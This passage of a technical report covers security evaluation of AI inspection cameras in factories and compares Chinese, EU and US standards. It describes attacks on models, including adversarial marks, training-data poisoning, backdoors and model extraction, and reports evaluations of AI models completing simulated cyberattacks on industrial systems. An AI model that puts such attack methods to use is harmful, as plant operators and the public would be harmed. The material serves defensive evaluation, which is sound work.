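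Certification is a formal statement by an authority that has reviewed an evaluation. Patel, a former product evaluator, stresses that it covers only one version in one configuration at one point in time. If the plant switches on a remote-access service that was off during the tests, the certificate no longer applies. A certificate can mislead even within these limits. Patel cites a certified PIN-entry device that researchers defeated with a small hole in the case and a paperclip.

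"Certified" also has a mathematical meaning, as in the guarantees from randomised smoothing. *Position* (2025) argues that such certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security. For a camera, the guarantee covers small changes to a picture but not a stolen model file or a raised threshold.

Continuous monitoring tracks the camera's behavior in use, for example by recording the share of parts it rejects each day. It can reveal a change that happened after the evaluation. A month without unusual readings doesn't show that the camera would withstand an attack, because it may not have been attacked.

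### An evaluation of the inspection camera

An evaluation might assume that the attacker is a dishonest parts supplier with two skilled engineers and three months. The supplier has bought the same type of camera that the plant uses, can put marks on its own parts, and gets one of the plant's cameras for a day through a repair shop. It has no access to the plant's network.

The evaluation covers the camera with a stated hardware version, software version, model file, threshold and manual. It doesn't cover the machine that removes bad parts, so it can't show whether that machine checks the camera's messages. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

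| Part | Claim | Test | Pass mark | What voids the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Someone who has the camera for a day can't copy its model | Spend a day on each of three cameras, trying the debug port, storage, memory and network services | No usable copy of the model | New hardware or system software, or a newly published flaw in either |
| Model | A mark on up to 1% of the picture doesn't get cracked parts accepted | Search for marks for 15 days with full access to the model, then print the five best | For each mark, the camera rejects all 60 cracked parts that carry it | New weights, threshold, lens or lighting |
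| Training data | At most 0.1% of the training pictures lack a known source | Trace 3,000 randomly chosen pictures to the camera that took them and the person who labelled them | No gaps | Any added or relabelled pictures |
| Update process | The camera installs only newer versions that the manufacturer has signed | Offer unsigned, altered, wrongly signed and outdated versions, and cut the power during a valid update | It refuses all four and restarts with an intact signed version | New update software, or a new or leaked signing key |

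Before the platform test, the laboratory and the manufacturer should agree on what counts as a "usable copy". In the electromagnetic attack on the Jetson Orin Nano, a day of measurements yielded 316 parameters from one layer, and they should decide whether a result like that would be a failure. The evaluators should also practise on another camera before their day starts, since the supplier would do the same.

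For the model test, the evaluators should use cracked parts that the camera rejects when they are unmarked, because otherwise an acceptance wouldn't prove that the mark worked. They should also choose parts that weren't used in the search.

The training-data test can't detect a backdoor that a supplier introduces by marking parts if the plant photographs and labels those parts in good faith, because the records of where the pictures came from are perfect. The test only rules out large numbers of untraceable pictures, and a set of 50,000 that passes could still contain about 50 of them.

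Patel observes that evaluators find it harder to document a correct refusal than a success, because the record may show that a device refused something but not why. In the update test, the camera might reject the outdated version only because the file was damaged on the way. To check this, the evaluators can send the same file to a second camera that runs an even older version. If the second camera installs it, the file was intact and the first camera probably refused it because it was outdated.

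A buyer can't look up the right pass marks for a learned model. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a government research institute, reports in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* that methods for testing AI risks are seriously inadequate and hard to standardise, partly because results depend so much on the application. The report is mostly about large models, but inspection cameras have the same problem, because a pass mark that works for shiny brake discs may well not work for matt plastic.

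### What 300 failed attacks show

The $3/n$ rule for a detector's false alarms also applies to failed attacks. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 attempts without a success, the limit is 0.99%. The table gives some others.

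| Successful attacks | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 9.5% |
| 0 of 60 | 4.9% |
| 0 of 300 | 1.0% |
| 1 of 300 | 1.6% |
| 0 of 3,000 | 0.1% |

The attempts have to be independent. If the evaluators photograph each of 30 parts ten times, and the ten pictures of a part nearly always get the same result, they effectively have about 30 attempts and a limit near 9.5%. They also learn almost nothing more from offering the same unsigned update 300 times than from offering it once, because the camera will probably do the same thing every time. The model test above uses 300 parts, but only 60 for each mark. A perfect score shows that the five marks succeed less than 1% of the time on average, but any one of them could still succeed almost 5% of the time.

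A success rate of 1% may also be too high, because a supplier who sends 300 marked parts would then have a 95% chance of getting at least one accepted.

The 1% limit also holds only for random attempts, and a real attacker's attempts aren't random. In the earlier linear model with 10,000 pixels, random changes would have to move a cracked part's score about 67 times as far as they typically do to get it accepted. All 300 random attempts would fail, and so would 300 billion. An attacker who knows the weights would succeed on the first attempt with changes of the same size.

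The Common Criteria contain a similar rule for passwords. Where security depends on users' choices, evaluators should assume the worst case, so they consider the weakest password a user could choose rather than a typical one.

In a search for the worst case, each picture depends on the earlier ones, so evaluators can't draw a statistical conclusion just by counting the pictures they tried. They could count whole searches by independent teams instead, but few manufacturers would pay for ten teams, and the result would be weak. If all ten teams failed to find a working mark, the upper limit on a team's chance of success would still be 26%, at 95% confidence. That limit would apply only to teams of similar skill with similar time.

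Reporting how the search went is more useful. Suppose the camera rejects parts with a defect score above 0.5, and a cracked part normally scores 0.9. If the best mark found in 15 days lowers the score to 0.52, another week of searching might well be enough to get the cracked part accepted. If it lowers the score only to 0.88, the camera has a much wider margin, provided the search was competent.

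The laboratory can also check how good its searchers are at finding backdoors. A colleague could plant a different backdoor in each of ten copies of the model and give the copies to the searchers. Their failure to find a backdoor in the real camera is fairly good evidence against backdoors of that kind if they find nine of the ten planted ones, but very weak evidence if they find only two.

Statistics become useful again once the search is over, because the finished mark no longer changes and evaluators can measure its success rate on new, randomly chosen parts.

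### Which attacker to assume

The Common Criteria let evaluators assume a weaker attacker, one who can't tamper with the device, if only authorised people can reach it. This is reasonable for a camera in a locked cell, but not for the same camera at a repair shop. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) cites advice to assume that as little information as possible about the model is secret, which is also the rule in cryptography. This supports testing with full access to the model, especially since the supplier in the example owns the same type of camera.

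There is little evidence about real attackers. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 industrial practitioners and noted that little was known about attacks outside the laboratory. It found no organisational characteristic that predicted exposure to threats, so a plant can't conclude from the survey that firms like it are safe. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla as companies that had faced some degree of attack, but none of these examples comes from a production line. It also reports interviews with 28 organisations, most of which had no good means to protect their models or to detect and respond to attacks.

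Companies can't report attacks they don't detect. If a cracked part passes inspection because of an adversarial mark, the error looks like an ordinary miss, and nobody may ever examine the mark. Collections of case studies, such as the ATLAS knowledge base from the US research organisation MITRE, can show that a kind of attack is possible, but not how often it happens.

Many security specialists expect attackers to take simpler routes than attacking the model. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* argues that a reasonable attacker who can reach the same goal another way with fewer resources will probably do so. Logging in with a default password and raising the camera's threshold takes minutes, whereas finding a reliable mark may take weeks. Ransomware groups don't need adversarial samples to do damage. On this view, spending most of an evaluation's budget on the model protects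 against the least likely attack.

That argument depends on what the attacker can reach. The dishonest supplier has no access to the plant's network, but its parts pass in front of the camera every day, so marking them may be its easiest route other than bribery. The argument also weakens each time the plant closes one of the simple routes.

Others expect skilled attacks to get cheaper because AI systems can do more of the work. The best measurements come from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in May 2026. It estimates how long a human expert would need for tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses, including through reverse engineering (working out how software functions without its source code). In November 2025, AISI estimated that this task length was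 doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, a rate that would make the tasks about six times as long after a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than that trend, although AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a lasting change.

AISI also tested whole attacks on simulated networks. Mythos Preview completed one, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. The tests did not measure attacks on an inspection model, and an electromagnetic attack would still require a probe and an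 opened case. But reverse engineering a camera's software is close to the tasks AISI tested, and a model that writes code well could probably help program a search for marks.

Both views imply that a plant with a limited budget should still have passwords, network services and updates tested first, because simple attacks also become easier when expertise is easier to obtain. They differ on how long a pass remains valid. The Common Criteria rate an attack partly by the expertise it needs, so if software supplies that expertise, a residual vulnerability can become exploitable without any change to the camera. A plant that keeps a camera for 15 years should therefore want the evaluation to date its assumptions about the attacker, as well as the certificate.

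### Four changes that test a certificate

Evaluations under the Common Criteria take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Patel. If a plant retrains its camera's model every month and a full evaluation takes six months, each result will describe a model about six versions old. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that evaluators may need to re-examine only the updated component if it keeps to its agreed interface with the rest of the system.

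After a terminal's model is retrained, the platform and update results can still apply because neither depends on the weights, but the model and training-data results no longer do. The new model accepts the same pictures and returns the same kind of score, but this is no evidence that it resists the same marks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing each version with the previous one. Evaluators can do this with little effort by rerunning the old marks, and they should also run a new search because the old one was run against different weights.

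A laboratory should test the model file that the camera runs, not the larger one it was compressed from. To fit a network into a camera, a manufacturer may round its weights from 16 bits to 8, which can let an attack succeed without changing the accuracy results. Suppose a part passes if its score is above 0, good parts score 2, and cracked parts score −3. The most effective known adversarial mark raises a cracked part's score to −0.1, so the part still fails. If rounding adds 0.2 to every score, the accuracy test gives the same results as before, but the marked part now scores 0.1 and passes.

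If a terminal gets a sensor from a new supplier, the model file stays the same, so its digital fingerprint still matches and the terminal still passes an integrity check. But image chips respond to near-infrared light unless a filter blocks it. If the new sensor has a weaker filter, ink that people can't see may appear as a dark mark in the picture, which an attacker could use without inspectors noticing. The sensor may also contain its own software. This change requires a new model test and at least a partial platform test.

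If a camera keeps adjusting its weights after sale, it is no longer the version that was evaluated, and after a month no two cameras are the same. Evaluators can still test the limits on what it may learn. If it can change only its threshold, within a range of 0.45 to 0.55, they can run the model test at 0.55, where the camera accepts the most defects. If it passes there, it passes everywhere in the range. If thousands of weights can change, evaluators have no such shortcut. A certificate for the original weights then gives almost no assurance, and the manufacturer has to add protection during use. The China Academy's report describes energy companies that already require AI modules in new power plants and coal-chemical projects to have anomaly detection during operation, integrity checks and a way to restore an earlier safe version.

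### When to evaluate again

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is about the largest AI developers, recommends that a certificate state the conditions it rests on and the changes that require a new evaluation. The same would work for a camera:

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or compressed weights, or a new threshold | Model test, and the training-data test if the pictures changed |
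| New sensor, lens or lighting | Model test, and the platform test if there are new electronics |
| New system software or signing key | Platform and update tests |
| New exposure, such as remote access or an outside repair shop | Choice of attacker, then every claim that depended on it |
| A published attack, or tools that make a known one much cheaper | Rating of residual vulnerabilities, then the affected tests |
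| Defective parts that the camera should have caught | Investigation first, then any test that the cause calls into question |

The fifth trigger is easy to miss because nothing about the camera changes. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) proposes having AI agents repeatedly attack a product with current methods, so that the certificate confirms continuous testing instead of security on one date. This would keep the assumed attacker up to date, but enrolment in a testing programme doesn't mean that the product passed the latest round, so a buyer would need to see the date and result. A plant should also let such agents attack only a spare camera with the same model, because an attack on a live one might stop the line.

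*R-BED* (2026) distinguishes continuous monitoring and reassessment after an event from calendar reviews and scheduled challenges. It presents its scheme as a proposal and treats the claim that its way of allocating monitoring is beneficial as an untested hypothesis. For the camera, a calendar review could be an annual check that the version, settings and access rules still match the certificate. A scheduled challenge could be a new two-day search for marks on the spare camera, even if nobody has reported a change.

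## Official requirements and test schemes in China, the EU and the United States

MIIT and seven other government bodies drew up China's "AI + Manufacturing" opinions, which are dated 25 December 2025. The ministry published them on 7 January 2026. Article 18 lists technologies that China should "tackle", including security protection for industrial model algorithms, "training data protection, adversarial example detection, and smart terminal device security evaluation" (translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University).

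These are research goals. Article 18 doesn't require factories to buy detectors or have their cameras tested, and it doesn't define success for any of the four technologies. The opinions set 2027 targets of 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical applications, but the security goal for that year is only to "comprehensively enhance" governance.

Under Article 19, the authorities are to write standards for grading and evaluating AI in industry and for responding to emergencies, build systems that monitor risks and give early warning, and draft guidelines for reporting and sharing information about AI security risks. A shared record of incidents would provide some of the missing evidence about real attacks on production lines, if companies notice and report them.

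### Where Chinese companies already have duties

Appendix 2 of the opinions is a guide for manufacturers, and its three articles on security mix encouragement with existing law:

| Article | Content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Grade data, assess its risks, and control access during labelling and training | Data Security Law and MIIT's trial rules on industrial data |
| 25 | Regularly test large industrial models for hallucination, accuracy and robustness, filter inputs and outputs, check suppliers | Mainly encouragement |
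| 26 | Grade the company's own systems, register them, protect them accordingly and fix what evaluations find | Cybersecurity Law and rules on industrial internet security |

The duties in Articles 24 and 26 come from the laws those articles cite, so they would exist without the opinions. They cover a data historian or a plant network whether or not anyone trains a model on its data. Article 25 comes closest to addressing adversarial samples because it mentions robustness, but it concerns large models, so it doesn't clearly apply to a small neural network in an inspection camera.

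Appendix 2 also advises companies to choose numerical measures before choosing a model. For production, these include the rates of missed warnings and false alarms. This is sound advice for any detector, but the appendix gives no acceptable value for either rate.

### Numbers for research projects

Some numbers appear in *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2025), a call for companies and institutes to take on AI development tasks. Three of its tasks concern the security of AI itself, with targets for 2027:

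- A tool that attacks open-source models with at least 80% success and then hardens them. Hardening should cut the success of unknown attacks by at least 80% and cost at most 3% of the model's performance.
- A data protection platform that detects poisoned data with at least 95% accuracy.
- An evaluation platform that covers at least ten kinds of attack, including prompt attacks and jailbreaks, which get a language model to ignore its safety rules.

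The second target is meaningless without a detection rate and a false-positive rate. If 100 records in an archive of 100,000 are poisoned, a scanner that never flags anything still classifies 99.9% of the records correctly. The first target is ambiguous. If attacks succeed 90% of the time before hardening, a relative cut of 80% leaves a success rate of 18%, while a cut of 80 percentage points leaves 10%.

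The same call includes tasks for smart terminals and the models that run on them. These tasks set targets for speed, accuracy and sales, such as a delay of at most 50 ms and an accuracy loss of at most 3% after compression, but none of the tasks requires a security evaluation.

### A training-data standard for public chatbots

The letters in front of a Chinese standard's number show its status. GB marks a mandatory national standard, GB/T a recommended one, GB/Z a guiding technical document, and T/ an association standard. A recommended standard can still bind a company if a law or contract refers to it. Inside a standard, 应 ("shall") marks a requirement and 宜 ("should") a recommendation, so a voluntary standard can contain requirements for anyone who chooses to follow it.

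The Chinese national standard closest to training data protection is GB/T 45652, *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). It took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires providers to encrypt data in transit, keep backups, separate training data by batch, and label each batch so that they can trace it. It also recommends, but does not require, that they check for poisoned data, both the kind that makes a model worse overall and the kind that causes errors on inputs with chosen features. An assessor reads the system's logs to see whether the provider ran this check, but a provider that didn't can still pass.

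The standard's numerical pass marks concern illegal or harmful content. Assessors read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of such content. They also run filters over at least 10% of the data, with a pass mark of 98%. These marks would be far too loose for poisoning. A sample of 4,000 can contain 160 bad items and still pass, while Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model with only 250 poisoned documents. If those 250 were hidden among a million documents, a random sample of 4,000 would contain one on average and none 37% of the time.

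The test of data origins is more useful for a plant. Assessors take at least 1,000 samples from each type of source and check that every sample has a record of where it came from. If all 1,000 do, the share of data without a record is probably below 0.3%.

The standard defines generative AI services as those that produce text, pictures, sound or video for the public, so it does not cover an inspection camera or a maintenance assistant that only a plant's own staff can use. The companion standard, GB/T 45654, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. According to CSET's translation, it mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

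### Chinese tests for algorithms

GB/T 42888, SAMR's *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023), took effect on 1 March 2024. It covers machine-learning algorithms from design to retirement, so it can apply to a predictive model in a factory. It is meant for developers and assessors, and regulators can use it as a reference. Both annexes deal with online recommendation services, which have little in common with industrial systems such as water plants.

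A more detailed test method builds on it. 四川省网络空间安全协会's *Assessment specification for security of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2025), a standard from a cybersecurity association in Sichuan province, took effect on 29 December 2025. It requires evaluators to run white-box and black-box attacks on classification models. In the white-box test, they load the model, compute gradients, build adversarial samples from them and count how many succeed. The standard also requires adversarial training, encrypted storage of the model's parameters and a way to restore an earlier version after a bad update. For federated learning, the evaluators simulate an attack that reconstructs data from gradients.

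The standard sorts algorithms into four levels and gives example thresholds, which evaluators can adapt to the application:

| Measure for classifiers | Basic | Standard | Enhanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | Over 30% | At most 30% | At most 10% | At most 5% |
| Agreement between a thief's imitation and the original | Over 30% | At most 30% | At most 10% | At most 5% |
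| Average queries per successful attack | Under 5 | At least 5 | At least 10 | At least 30 |

These thresholds are the closest thing to official pass marks for adversarial samples, but buyers should be careful with them. The first row is meaningful only with a limit on how much the attacker may change the input, and the thresholds don't specify one. With a limit of 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison classified 93.6% of clean pictures correctly and 75.3% of attacked ones. Attacks therefore succeeded on about 20% of the pictures it had classified correctly, which puts it at the "standard" level. If a supplier reports "strict", a buyer should first ask whether the test used smaller changes or a weaker attack.

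The requirement in the second row doesn't work for a camera that only accepts or rejects parts. For any part, either an imitation that accepts everything or one that rejects everything will agree with the camera. One of the two must therefore agree at least half the time, so no such camera can keep agreement below 50%, however well it protects its model. The requirement in the third row is very weak, because 30 queries take only three seconds at ten pictures per second.

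Because the standard averages its measures, a model can also be rated strict despite a weak result on one of them. In the standard's worked example, a text generator scores 96 for refusing improper requests and 95 for resisting imitation. The average is 95.5, and any average of 75 or more counts as strict. By the same arithmetic, a model that refuses every improper request but whose imitation agrees with it half the time would average 75 and also count as strict, although its result for imitation alone is at the basic level.

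The standard's definition of an adversarial sample covers only changes that people can hardly notice. The test may therefore not cover a visible mark on a cracked part, even though this is one of the easier attacks for a supplier to carry out.

### What has happened since January 2026

The clearest follow-up for factories comes from Jiangsu province. In March, the provincial government's *Jiangsu Formulates New Guidelines for AI Application Security in the Manufacturing Sector* (2026) announced 60 worked cases: 9 at entry level, 20 at basic level and 31 at advanced level. The levels are meant to reflect the different protection that small workshops and large plants need. The announcement presents the guidelines as help for companies and mentions no tests that companies must pass.

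National work is at an earlier stage. In January, the secretariat of TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released for comment a draft guide to the secure use of AI. According to CAICT (2026), the research academy helping to write a draft industry standard on the security of AI terminals, that draft was still under discussion at a meeting in Yichang on 15 April.

China has a finished series for AI terminals, which SAMR's *关于批准发布《人工智能终端智能化分级 第1部分：参考框架》等16项国家标准化指导性技术文件的公告* (2026) approved on 30 April as guiding technical documents. SESEC's *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products* (2026) explains that the nine parts of the series grade how intelligent consumer devices are, so a high grade for a headset is not evidence that its model is hard to steal.

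### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Article 10 adds duties for training data, including recording where it came from.

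"Where appropriate" leaves a lot open. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't specify how large a change a system must withstand. Such details are left mostly to technical standards. A provider who follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally listed for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

The duties also start later than planned. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law, the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

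### When an industrial system is high-risk

Most industrial models are probably not high-risk under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act. Two kinds of high-risk AI in the Act matter for industry. The first is AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The second is AI that is a safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

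| System | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that sorts cracked parts from good ones | No | It checks quality and performs no safety function for the machine |
| Camera that stops a robot when a person comes near | Yes, if the machine needs outside assessment | Its failure could injure someone |
| Model that predicts when a pump will need repair | No | It plans maintenance, unless safety depends on it |
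| Model that watches water pressure to protect a public supply | Yes | It is a safety component of critical infrastructure |
| Detector that only looks for intruders in the same supply | No | The Act's introduction excludes components used solely for cybersecurity |

The last row is relevant to the anomaly detectors in SWaT research. If a utility installed one purely to find attacks, Article 15 would not require the detector itself to withstand poisoning or concealed attacks. That requirement would probably apply if the same detector also triggered a safety shutdown.

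The treatment of machinery was in dispute while the EU negotiated the Omnibus, so a machine builder should check the amended Act before relying on the first route.

The main duties fall on the provider, normally the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. A plant that builds a high-risk model for its own use becomes the provider. For infrastructure, providers carry out the required assessment themselves, so a model can pass without an independent laboratory having tested it with attacks.

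Retraining can require a new assessment if it counts as a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after their sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count. A provider could therefore define in advance which data a monthly retraining may use and which tests each new version must pass. Systems already in use before the duties begin are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, so equipment with a working life of 15 years could stay outside the rules for a long time.

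### EU rules for the device

The Cyber Resilience Act covers ordinary inspection cameras too, because it applies to nearly all products with software and a direct or indirect data connection. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must sell them with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also protect stored data, programs and settings against unauthorised access and changes, and provide security updates for as long as they expect customers to use the product, normally at least five years. These requirements address default passwords, open debug ports, unsigned updates and defect thresholds that anyone can raise.

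Duties to report vulnerabilities began earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send a first warning within 24 hours, including for products it sold before the main duties start. It is less clear whether a printed mark that fools a camera's model counts as a vulnerability under this rule. The Act's essential requirements don't mention adversarial samples, but according to its introduction, manufacturers of high-risk AI should consider both adversarial samples and poisoning when they assess risks.

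Manufacturers of ordinary products can assess their own compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. If a product is also a high-risk AI system, meeting that act's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act.

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires machine builders to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and machines must record changes to that software. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. An outside body must assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". It is still unsettled whether that phrase covers a model that learned from data but no longer changes after sale.

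Both laws need technical standards to turn their general duties into tests. For industrial equipment, the obvious starting point is IEC 62443, an international series on the security of industrial control systems. European standards bodies are adapting parts of it for the Cyber Resilience Act. The series defines four security levels by the threat a system should withstand, from accidental misuse at level 1 to attacks by well-resourced specialists at level 4. Its requirements cover matters such as user accounts, software integrity and network separation. They would help keep an attacker away from the historian, but they include no test for poisoned records or adversarial samples, so a camera that meets them could still accept a cracked part with an adversarial mark on it.

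ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard published around the turn of 2026, deals specifically with AI. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to retirement. To follow the standard, developers must document where training data came from, design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and test their security before release. Operators should also watch for unusual behaviour that could come from drift or poisoning. The standard is voluntary and has no pass marks. It gives suppliers a good framework, but they still have to decide which attacks to test and how many failures to accept.

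### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires industrial models to withstand these attacks. NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, gives engineers common names for attacks and describes possible defences and their limits. It is voluntary and contains no requirements, so nobody can be certified against it. A plant can use it to check whether a contract or test plan has left out a type of attack.

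CISA's joint guidance of December 2025 is also voluntary, but is written for operators of industrial plants. It has four principles: understand AI and its risks, decide whether AI suits the task, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safes. For example, it advises operators to ask suppliers which products contain AI and what happens to the plant's data. A contract clause that stops a supplier from training its general model on one customer's readings would protect the training data before any technical defence is applied. Operators should also be able to carry on safely when the AI fails, which limits the damage from an adversarial sample even if it goes undetected.

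Some US operators have binding cybersecurity duties from other sources. Companies that run the high-voltage grid must follow the NERC CIP reliability standards, which cover access to important control computers and changes to them. A model on such a computer benefits from these controls, but the standards don't require tests of its resistance to poisoning or adversarial samples.

### The three tasks compared

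In the table, "requires" applies only within an instrument's scope, and for a voluntary standard only to those who choose to follow it.

| Instrument | Status | Training data protection | Adversarial sample detection | Terminal security evaluation | Numerical pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT's opinions | Policy | Research goal, plus existing data laws | Research goal | Research goal | None |
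| 2025 development tasks | Targets for projects | Target for finding poisoned data | Target for hardening models, not for detection | Omits | Project targets only |
| GB/T 45652 (SAMR) | Voluntary, public generative AI | Requires traceability, recommends poisoning checks | Omits | Omits | Yes, for harmful content |
| T/CSAS 0030 (四川省网络空间安全协会) | Voluntary | Requires | Requires attack tests and defences | Covers the model and the system it runs on, not the whole terminal | Example thresholds |
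| AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems | Requires | Requires where appropriate | Requires an assessment of the AI system, often by the provider | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding | Requires general protection of data in the product | Omits from its essential requirements | Requires, often by the manufacturer | None |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding | Requires protection of safety-critical data | Omits by name | Requires for safety functions, by an outside body if self-evolving | None |
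| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Requires | Requires resistance, recommends monitoring | Requires security tests of the AI system | None |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Voluntary | Describes defences | Describes defences | Omits | None |
| CISA's joint guidance | Voluntary | Recommends | Recommends oversight and fail-safes, no specific detector | Recommends testing and questions to suppliers | None |
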